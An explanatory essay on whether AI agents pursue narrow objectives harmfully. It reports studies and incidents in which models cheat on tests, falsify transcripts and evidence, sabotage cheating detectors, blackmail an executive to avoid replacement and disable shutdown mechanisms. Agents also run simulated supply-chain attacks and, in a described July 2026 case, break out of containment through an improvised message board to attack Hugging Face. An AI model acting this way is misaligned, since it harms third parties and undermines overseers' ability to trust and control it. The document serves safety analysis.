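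Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes misbehave unpredictably and cause something like an industrial accident, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They suggest this is because a language model is a system whose state changes with each word or action, and very few such systems optimise a fixed objective, so developers should not expect to get an optimiser without considerable effort.

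This conclusion has limits because incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even as a model becomes less biased and less erratic. For example, if squared bias falls from 8 to 0.2 and variance falls from 2 to 0.8, incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

The measure can also classify purposeful behaviour as incoherent. Suppose an agent attacks an outside computer in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the right number of attacks is zero. Scoring each run 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise gives

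$$\text{bias}^2=p^2,\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p),\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=1-p$$

An agent that attacks in 30 percent of runs would score 0.7, even if it spent hours in each of those runs working methodically towards the same target. An agent can therefore behave differently from one run to the next and still be very consistent within a single run.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believed that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, so the experiments hardly test the second part, and this is their most important limit. The researchers worry that where the objective is badly specified, this part would come to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error would shrink. Their results therefore make a stable hidden goal look less likely,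 but they don't show that a bad proxy is less dangerous, and the researchers recommend more work on reward hacking and misspecified goals.

### Cheating on hard tasks

Researchers can examine that danger more directly by giving AI systems tasks with a loophole. In early 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language-model agents to win at chess against a very strong engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. The older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

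The set-up encouraged cheating, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the models behaved differently from one another under the same conditions. The opponent was practically unbeatable, and the agents were told to win but not explicitly told to play fairly. A person given the same instructions might have thought the exercise was a hacking puzzle.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models from all the leading AI companies for similar behaviour. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased it, and so did letting a model reason for longer. Standard precautions applied when the models were used did not eliminate it. In most test environments, at least one model rarely exploited the loophole, which is further evidence that the tests did not force models to cheat.

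If training on scores makes systems pursue scores, one would expect the link with reinforcement learning. But the link could also exist because training happened to reward particular tricks, which the models then repeated in the tests. The researchers had no access to the companies' training environments, so they could not tell how much of the behavior came from such tricks and how much came from the general style of reasoning that this training produces.

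AI agents also cheat in tests that are not designed to provoke cheating. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, assessed whether agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might begin to operate outside their developers' control. It published the results of this pilot assessment in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). On the hardest tasks, 16 percent of successful runs involved cheating, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about the findings. One agent removed the traces of what it had done. Another submitted fabricated evidence that its work was complete. An agent that had accidentally seen the right answer made its estimate look less certain so that it would not seem suspiciously accurate.

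These cases go further than the boat race because the agents concealed what they did, which is useful only if someone might check. The last agent adjusted its answer to what a checker would believe, and an analysis of its internal activity found features related to avoiding suspicion. This looks like pursuit of a goal, though the goal may have been only to get credit for the task. METR did not conclude that the agents had coherent long-term goals, according to the same article. The 16 percent figure covers only successes on the hardest tasks, where honest success is rarer, so it doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

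The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) searched its own cybersecurity tests for the same thing. In these tests, a model must hack a simulated network to find a hidden string of characters, while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside those limits or that the rules forbid. A language model reviewed the records for violations and may have missed some, so the results are lower bounds. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the exercise.

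More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI infers that the details of each developer's training matter a good deal, which counts against the claim that capability alone makes a system pursue its score regardless of the consequences. But a more capable model could do more damage while cheating at the same rate.

When the researchers later asked the models about their conduct, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but in some records the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

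### How cheating in training can spread

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to use them.

The model also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks. It reasoned deceptively about its own aims and cooperated with fictional criminals. When the researchers asked it to help write software to detect cheating, it deliberately weakened the software in 12 percent of attempts. Ordinary safety training based on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still often misbehaved when working as an agent.

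When the researchers changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. If rewards had simply taught the model to seek reward by any means, permission should have made little difference, because the model earned the same rewards either way. The result fits better with imitation. In the text that models learn from, people who break rules often do other bad things too, so a model that learns to cheat against the rules may also pick up those other behaviours. Cheating with permission doesn't break a rule, so it would be less likely to have this effect.

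Anthropic trained the model for this experiment. The researchers chose tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating and supplied the methods, so the 12 percent is not an estimate for commercial models. The study identifies a way for a narrow fault in the training objective to have broad effects without the system ever forming a plan.

### Blackmail and shutdown

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models protect themselves or their goals by putting 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

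Some versions of the experiment gave the model a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, and others only threatened to replace the model. Either was enough to produce blackmail in many models. The theory of instrumental goals predicts this result, but a model imitating a thriller could also produce it. In a thriller, a threatened character who knows a compromising secret uses it, and without the threat the writer would have no reason to include the blackmail.

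Anthropic also deliberately left the models few gentler ways of achieving the goal and placed the secret where they would find it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This suggests that the model did not resort to blackmail just because it thought it was being tested. But the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, and those statements could as easily have been justifications for its choice as causes of it.

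In a follow-up in the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It describes the work as an active search for substantial misalignment. Such a search can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs when nobody is looking for it.

Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that this happened because the instructions told the models to complete the problems without making clear that shutdown took priority. When they made this explicit, the resistance disappeared in the cases they tested. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered with the shutdown mechanism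 when told not to.

So ambiguous instructions explain part of the result. Explaining the rest does not require a survival instinct, because training a model to complete tasks already gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

### Attacks inside a simulation

By September 2026 the tests involved much more capable agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, before its public release. AISI gave Astra a security exercise inside a simulation of the wider internet to see whether it would go outside the exercise and carry out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use.

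Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity, and the tests did not touch any live system.

This attack is harder to explain as habit than cheating at chess was, because it takes many steps, each useful only for the ones that follow. Persuading a reviewer, for instance, matters only as a way to get the code accepted. The attacks also show why a measure of consistency between runs can mislead. By the calculation above, Astra's attacks would have an error-incoherence of about 0.71 and Sol's about 0.94, even though completing an attack takes either model a sustained effort.

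The comparison between models does not clearly show how willing each one is to carry out a supply-chain attack. Completing one takes skill, so a weaker model might be equally willing but fail more often. AISI did find that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity in general at a higher rate than the other two, but willingness and ability are still hard to separate.

When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks on the simulated internet, but only occasionally. Much of the 29.2 percent therefore probably depended on unclear limits in the original instructions. Unlike the two older models, which never asked, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply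 was probably automatic.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. AISI judged from the records and earlier incidents that Astra might attempt the same behaviour elsewhere.

OpenAI gave a more favourable picture. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's launch, says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, says the launch announcement portrayed Astra as far better behaved than Sol and left out independent findings that undercut this. OpenAI's longer system card does describe those findings.

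Both accounts may be accurate. A model could respect a clearly stated target and still overstep when the limits are vague, which would also fit the drop after AISI rewrote its instructions. If so, no single number can measure how strongly Astra pursues a task at other people's expense, and a ranking from one test may reverse in another.

### Changing the facts and running the model again

Most of these tests do not show what drove the behaviour. Researchers can learn more by restarting the model from a chosen point in a recorded run and changing one fact. Anthropic (2026) did this after several Claude models reached real systems through misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

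The models had been told that they had no internet access, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. If this belief explained its attack, evidence against the belief should have stopped it. Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

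The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but tended not to when that would have meant abandoning the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It also reports a separate tendency, which it calls recklessness, to keep trying to solve a task even when that could cause harm.

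Other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns.

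AISI applied a similar method to a separate Mythos 5 incident. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that researchers gave the model a standard summary of its work so far, and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Repeatedly editing the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attack. The model often agreed that the attack would do harm and then carried it out. When it misjudged whether a target was real, it always mistook a real target for a simulated one.

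Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic replayed this incident. Starting from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, while three other models did so in between 0 and 13 percent. The situation therefore did not force every model to attack.

These replays are the best evidence so far that a trained system can pursue an objective in roughly the way the theory describes. Mythos 5 mostly continued after learning that its target was real, as a system pursuing only its task would. It also kept looking for new routes when earlier ones failed, which a fixed habit would not explain. It was not a pure optimiser, though, because sufficiently clear evidence stopped it in Anthropic's experiment.

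It is less clear where this tendency came from. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in the records of reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the tendency does not seem to come directly from the rewards. Adding more training environments designed to encourage good behaviour reduced it. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. They acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to say how they would treat real people.

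Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but METR has agreed to investigate independently. If the finding holds, it is evidence that these models were not secretly pursuing long-term aims of their own. It is less reassuring about an agent like the one on the power grid, which could black out a district by pursuing exactly the task its owners set.

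## What has happened when AI agents pursued narrow goals on real systems?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this; they were looking for information that might help them pass a test of hacking skill.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI gave them the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free computing and could remove confidential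 details from what they published. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got inside. The agents were told that they would fail if they used any other route.

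OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It launched tens of thousands of agents at once and let some of them run for days. Each was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

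Many of the tasks had no proper solution, because the specified flaw did not allow anyone to break in. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 percent of them. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

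$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join these discussions. This is what one would expect from greater optimisation pressure, because an agent that keeps searching after trying every permitted route has only forbidden routes left.

### Notes in the software store

The agents all installed software from the same internal store, which its makers had not designed to keep users apart. On 12 May, during an earlier training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store.

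People noticed some of this at the time. An internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet in late May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the store. The next day, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the store to pass messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents used the store so heavily that it went offline on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt it, wiped the messages and closed the route that had given agents control. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet just after midnight.

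On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task worked out a new way to leave messages and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this new message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Looking for a way past a check that did not exist

Within a few hours, the agents worked out how the test generates its flags, so any of them could calculate its own flag without breaking into anything. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. That would have been ordinary reward hacking, and the only damage would have been a meaningless test result.

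The agents did not know this. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found the flag by the wrong route. An agent whose transcript already contained the calculated flag described itself as "poisoned". To make the flag appear legitimate, the agents tried to swap the target software for an easier version, falsify their transcripts, and tamper with the scoring. One agent acted as organiser and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

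Some agents tried to find out what the scorer really did by leaving behind small programs that would report on the scoring after the agents had finished. One of these agents decided the calculated flag was probably good enough and abandoned a riskier plan, but the group kept looking.

This search led them to Hugging Face. They hoped its private datasets would include records of earlier attempts at the test, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. The next morning, the same agent tricked a Hugging Face server into revealing private data, and in the afternoon another agent began running its own commands on the company's systems. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack.

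There is no sign that the attack helped the agents. The organiser sent some of them to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test's target software, but they found none. Others found little that would help them fool the scorer, and by 13 July the group still had no general way past the check it imagined. Wijk and colleagues did not examine what each agent finally submitted, so some may have passed anyway. Many could not finish because a large share of the runs, including those of all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped together early on 12 July. The investigators could not establish why.

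### The damage

The agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. They also copied passwords and keys for the company's cloud accounts, private network and messaging platform. They went from a single unit to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. One agent proposed a change to private source code with a misleading description that made it sound harmless, but nobody accepted the change.

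Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets.

The agents also broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base for the attack. They stored tools and stolen credentials in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. That intrusion set off an alert, and while investigating it the next day, OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face.

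By then the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face had noticed it, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Wiener's worry about speed applies, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point but did not know what they were doing.

### Answers or the scorer?

The two accounts give different motives. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and early coverage such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also said the models broke in to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer.

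Their evidence comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They had Sol label every motive that each agent expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
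| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol judged that about 60 percent of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 percent by solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check Sol's labels closely, and they found the two motives hard to separate. For example, an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt for the solution it contained, or to see how the scorer had treated that solution.

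The agents could already calculate their flags, which fits better with Wijk and colleagues' account. But an agent that expected someone to check its method would also want an example of an acceptable method, which may be why so many still looked for solutions. OpenAI's report also describes attempts to deceive the scorer, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis.

What the agents wanted matters when choosing a remedy. If they only wanted answers, OpenAI could keep the answers somewhere safer, though that would have made little difference to agents that could calculate them. A stricter scorer would not have been enough on its own either, because these agents already believed they faced one and tried to deceive it. A stricter check helps only if agents cannot interfere with it or do not want to.

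Neither motive explains why agents helped one another so much. Many shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated to end its run for the group's benefit, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

OpenAI traces this cooperation to training in which agents worked together through an official tool. It believes the agents generalised from that tool to improvised channels, including ones they had no permission to use. If so, this is goal misgeneralisation, like the program that ran to the end of the level when the coin was elsewhere. Helping another agent usually meant helping with the assigned task during training, but on the message board it often meant helping an unfamiliar agent cheat.

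### They knew it was out of bounds

Many agents recognised that OpenAI had not authorised the attack. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues had Sol look for this kind of awareness in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts. Agents often wrote that they or others were doing something unintended, and the investigators found none that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the test. The sample is too small to show how many of the 700 agents understood this, but it rules out the explanation that every agent thought the attack was part of the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5, by contrast, repeatedly wrote that the real systems it attacked were simulated.

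Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. At least one refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent complied. So the agents could recognise, discuss and respect a boundary, yet they went on breaking into servers. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and these agents had a good deal of moral understanding but too little motivation to act on it.

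None of the agents told a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases across all the transcripts in which an agent considered doing so. One agent decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another thought there was no user it could notify.

At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts, almost always to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found little reasoning about hiding from people. The two accounts differ on whether any falsification worked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of their set, in which agents had faked the result of a command. The two groups may have examined different logs. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests.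 Better fakes would have been harder to notice, which matters because the transcripts are the main evidence of what the agents did.

### What training had rewarded

Unlike most outside researchers, OpenAI could look through its own training records, and it found that agents had earned rewards for similar behaviour.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a weakness that let it into the place where the original was stored, copied the original and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had excessive privileges, used them to take control of the computer, changed the time from there and also received a reward.

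OpenAI found that cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure also became more common in one of those runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

This is good evidence that the training objective was faulty in the same way as the later behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the faulty rewards caused the attack, because OpenAI does not describe training a comparable model without them. Much of the cheating OpenAI counted was also fairly mild, such as looking up an answer on a public website. As OpenAI points out, developers sometimes want a model to find a shortcut, so it can be hard to decide which shortcuts to penalise.

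### Other companies and other agents

Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed breaches involving their own AI systems. Anthropic's models reached real systems through misconfigured tests, whereas OpenAI's had to break out first. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also reportedly improvised message boards, so the behavior is not limited to one research model.

Breaches that companies announce are a poor guide to how often agents overstep, because nobody announces the runs in which nothing happened. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs on the live internet, or about 8 percent of runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 14 percent, and it may be quite different for other tasks. An unsanctioned action can also be far less serious than a break-in.

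In a smaller case, an OpenAI agent spent test currency belonging to another account. As in the Hugging Face attack, the agent used a resource because it was available and useful, even though it belonged to someone else.

### How many of the four links appeared?

The objective was imperfect because OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit particular flaws, but its scorer checked only for the right flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The actions did go against the purpose of the tasks, but the agents were still trying to get credit for completing them. The instructions told the agents which flaw to use, so they had not misread a vague request.

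The optimisation was also strong, since a very large number of agents searched long and inventively, but it was far from perfect. A system that knew the real scoring rule would have submitted the flag it had calculated and stopped. Marklund and colleagues show that limits on ability can make a poor proxy safer, but here the agents did more harm because they were wrong about the rule.

The third link, acquiring the means, is the most striking. The agents collected credentials, internet access, administrator rights and computing power, and they recruited other agents. Two-thirds of the agents that joined in the busiest hour showed a general interest in infrastructure or credentials, beyond any particular use for them. Nobody gave the agents these goals. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of behaviour, and it supports the claim that a system will take useful resources against people's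 wishes.

Self-preservation was much less evident. Agents ended their own runs to gather information for the group, usually when they thought they had little chance of passing. This is compatible with the theory, in which survival is valuable only for what it makes possible. When Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent assumed that the service was overloaded and waited, and another reported that its credential no longer worked. Neither reaction looks like a struggle to stay in control. But later agents could use what these agents had acquired. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software store.

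The fourth link, large and irreversible harm, did not occur. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials and locked the agents out, and OpenAI rebuilt the part of its infrastructure they had compromised. People cannot be certain of recovering every copy of private data, but this was far from a major disaster. The agents had enough access to do more damage. At least one of them chose not to restart or delete machines it had the power to delete. That restraint is somewhat reassuring, but nobody had planned it as a safeguard.

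### A failure of containment, or a warning?

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" and attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. The research model was never meant for release, and the company had switched off safeguards that normally apply to its customers' agents. In early experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

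On this reading, the lesson is mainly about security, just as a dangerous microbe escaping from a hospital's sealed laboratory would be a reason to improve the seals.

The same report calls the agents' abilities a "critical shift in the security landscape". In July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who called the incident unprecedented and "an important moment for AI safety". Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company's announcement was publicity first and an apology second. An AI company may well benefit from making its models sound formidable, so its wording deserves some suspicion. But Hugging Face detected and announced the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own agents, and the outside investigators examined the transcripts themselves.

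The two readings concern different causes, and the attack needed both. Working isolation would have kept the agents from harming anyone outside OpenAI, and agents that pursued only the task as instructed would have done no harm even with a hole in the isolation. Because the harm would not have happened with the right objective, this was a small-scale case of the mechanism that could cause a catastrophe. Weak containment determined how far the harm spread.

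The individual ingredients do not seem to be outliers. Agents had been setting up message boards since May. OpenAI acknowledges that at the scale of its training, it is difficult to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way. Developers also want agents to be persistent and cooperative. The full combination may be rare in any one run, but companies run enormous numbers of agents, so it could still occur.

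For the same reason, a hundredfold reduction is valuable but may not be enough. Suppose safeguards cut the share of agents that would break into a system they should leave alone from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000. A company running 40,000 agents should still expect about 20 break-ins. In July, hundreds of agents followed once one had shown them how. Safeguards might also make agents less willing to follow, but OpenAI's early experiments do not settle how well safeguards would work against a large group of agents that share their discoveries.

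Containment also had to withstand agents that were looking for ways out. OpenAI closed one route in early July, and the agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming. The agents differed in this way from a hazard such as a microbe, which does not look for weaknesses in its container. Carlsmith drew the same contrast with industrial accidents, and it applies here even though the agents were only trying to get a passing score.

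The evidence does not support the stronger warning that these agents were trying to take control from people. They showed little interest in deceiving humans, and the organiser seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once its agents found no link to the test. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and they did not assess OpenAI's proposed remedies. Better monitoring will help only if people act on what it finds, and on 27 June the staff who traced the activity to ExploitGym let the run continue.

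## How could the harm grow from computer systems to whole societies?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could only reach computer systems and data. Several further conditions could turn a breach like that into a catastrophe:

- Authority: the AI system controls something that large numbers of people depend on, such as electricity, payments, medical care or weapons. People may have given it this control, or it may have taken control because that helps with almost any objective.
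- Speed: the damage spreads before anyone can notice it, work out the cause and act.
- Many copies acting alike: the same fault appears in many places at once, so no healthy part of the system is left to take over.
- Irreversibility: people cannot restore what they have lost. A company can replace a stolen password, but nobody can bring back patients who died because a hospital lost power.

A catastrophe need not involve all four. Slow damage can be catastrophic if people depend on a system too much to switch it off, and a single system is enough if it controls something important.

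The effect of copying is easy to underestimate. Suppose 100 regional power grids each have an AI controller that fails on 1 percent of days, so that on average one fails each day. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least ten happen on the same day is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{100}\binom{100}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{100-k}\approx 7.6\times 10^{-8}$$

or about 1 in 13 million. But if the controllers are copies of one model and all fail in response to the same unusual input, the whole set fails together three or four times a year. A regulator who checked each grid separately would see no difference, because each controller still fails on 1 percent of days. Real copies would probably fall somewhere between these extremes, since their surroundings differ.

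### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-measured case of damage at this speed involved ordinary trading software. On 6 May 2010, US shares lost roughly a trillion dollars within minutes and regained most of it within half an hour. According to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, the Dow Jones index's loss on the day was 3.91 percent at 2:40 p.m. and reached 9.16 percent between 2:45 and 2:47.

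The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on its shares. It set its selling program to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume. The program took no account of price or time, according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

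Trading volume was a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. This proxy usually works, because a busy market can take a large sale without much change in price. But many of the buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold anything for long. They soon began trading the same contracts back and forth with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9 percent rule, that trading allowed the sale of about 2,400 more contracts, even though the fast traders had absorbed only about 200.

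The fall spread because markets are coupled, meaning that a change in one quickly forces changes in others. Traders who profit from price differences bought the cheap E-Mini and sold the matching shares, so share prices fell too. According to the regulators' account, summarised in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021), most participants stopped trading automatically because the sudden price change had triggered their risk limits. Some high-frequency firms carried on, took up most of the original sale, reached their own limits and then started selling as well. Each limit protected the firm that set it, but because so many firms had similar limits, buyers disappeared together, even though the firms' programs were not copies of one another.

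With so few buyers left, some shares traded at absurd prices, as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60 percent away from their values moments earlier, according to a passage quoted in *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017).

### Why the markets recovered

An automatic pause stopped the fall. Terrence Duffy (2010) of CME Group, which runs the E-Mini market, told a Senate committee that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts, triggering a five-second halt in trading. Buyers returned during the pause. By 3:00, most shares were back at sensible prices.

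No person could have made that decision in half a second. The pause worked because people had designed it beforehand and let it act as fast as the trading programs. The companies behind the shares were also unharmed, which gave buyers a good reason to return. The exchanges then cancelled the most extreme trades, which they could do because trades are records they can change. An AI system that damaged transformers or contaminated a water supply would leave people with much more to repair.

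Investigators still dispute how much the selling program contributed. CME Group objected that the program's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume, and that the program made less than 5 percent of sales in the worst three and a half minutes. CME also said that the program made more than half its sales while prices were rising. This is consistent with the official report, which said the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time the market turned upward.

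CME's percentages probably understate the program's effect, because so much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. According to the official report, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts during the fall than long-term buyers bought. The program sold 35,000, which is more than the entire gap. This does not prove that prices would have held without those sales, since other traders might have behaved differently too.

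*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) lists several other explanations, including delays in price data and a feedback loop in which prices become less informative as traders withdraw. It also cites a study of trading records that concluded high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader who had been placing large orders that he planned to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. His orders may have added to the pressure to sell, but they do not explain why other programs spread the fall so quickly.

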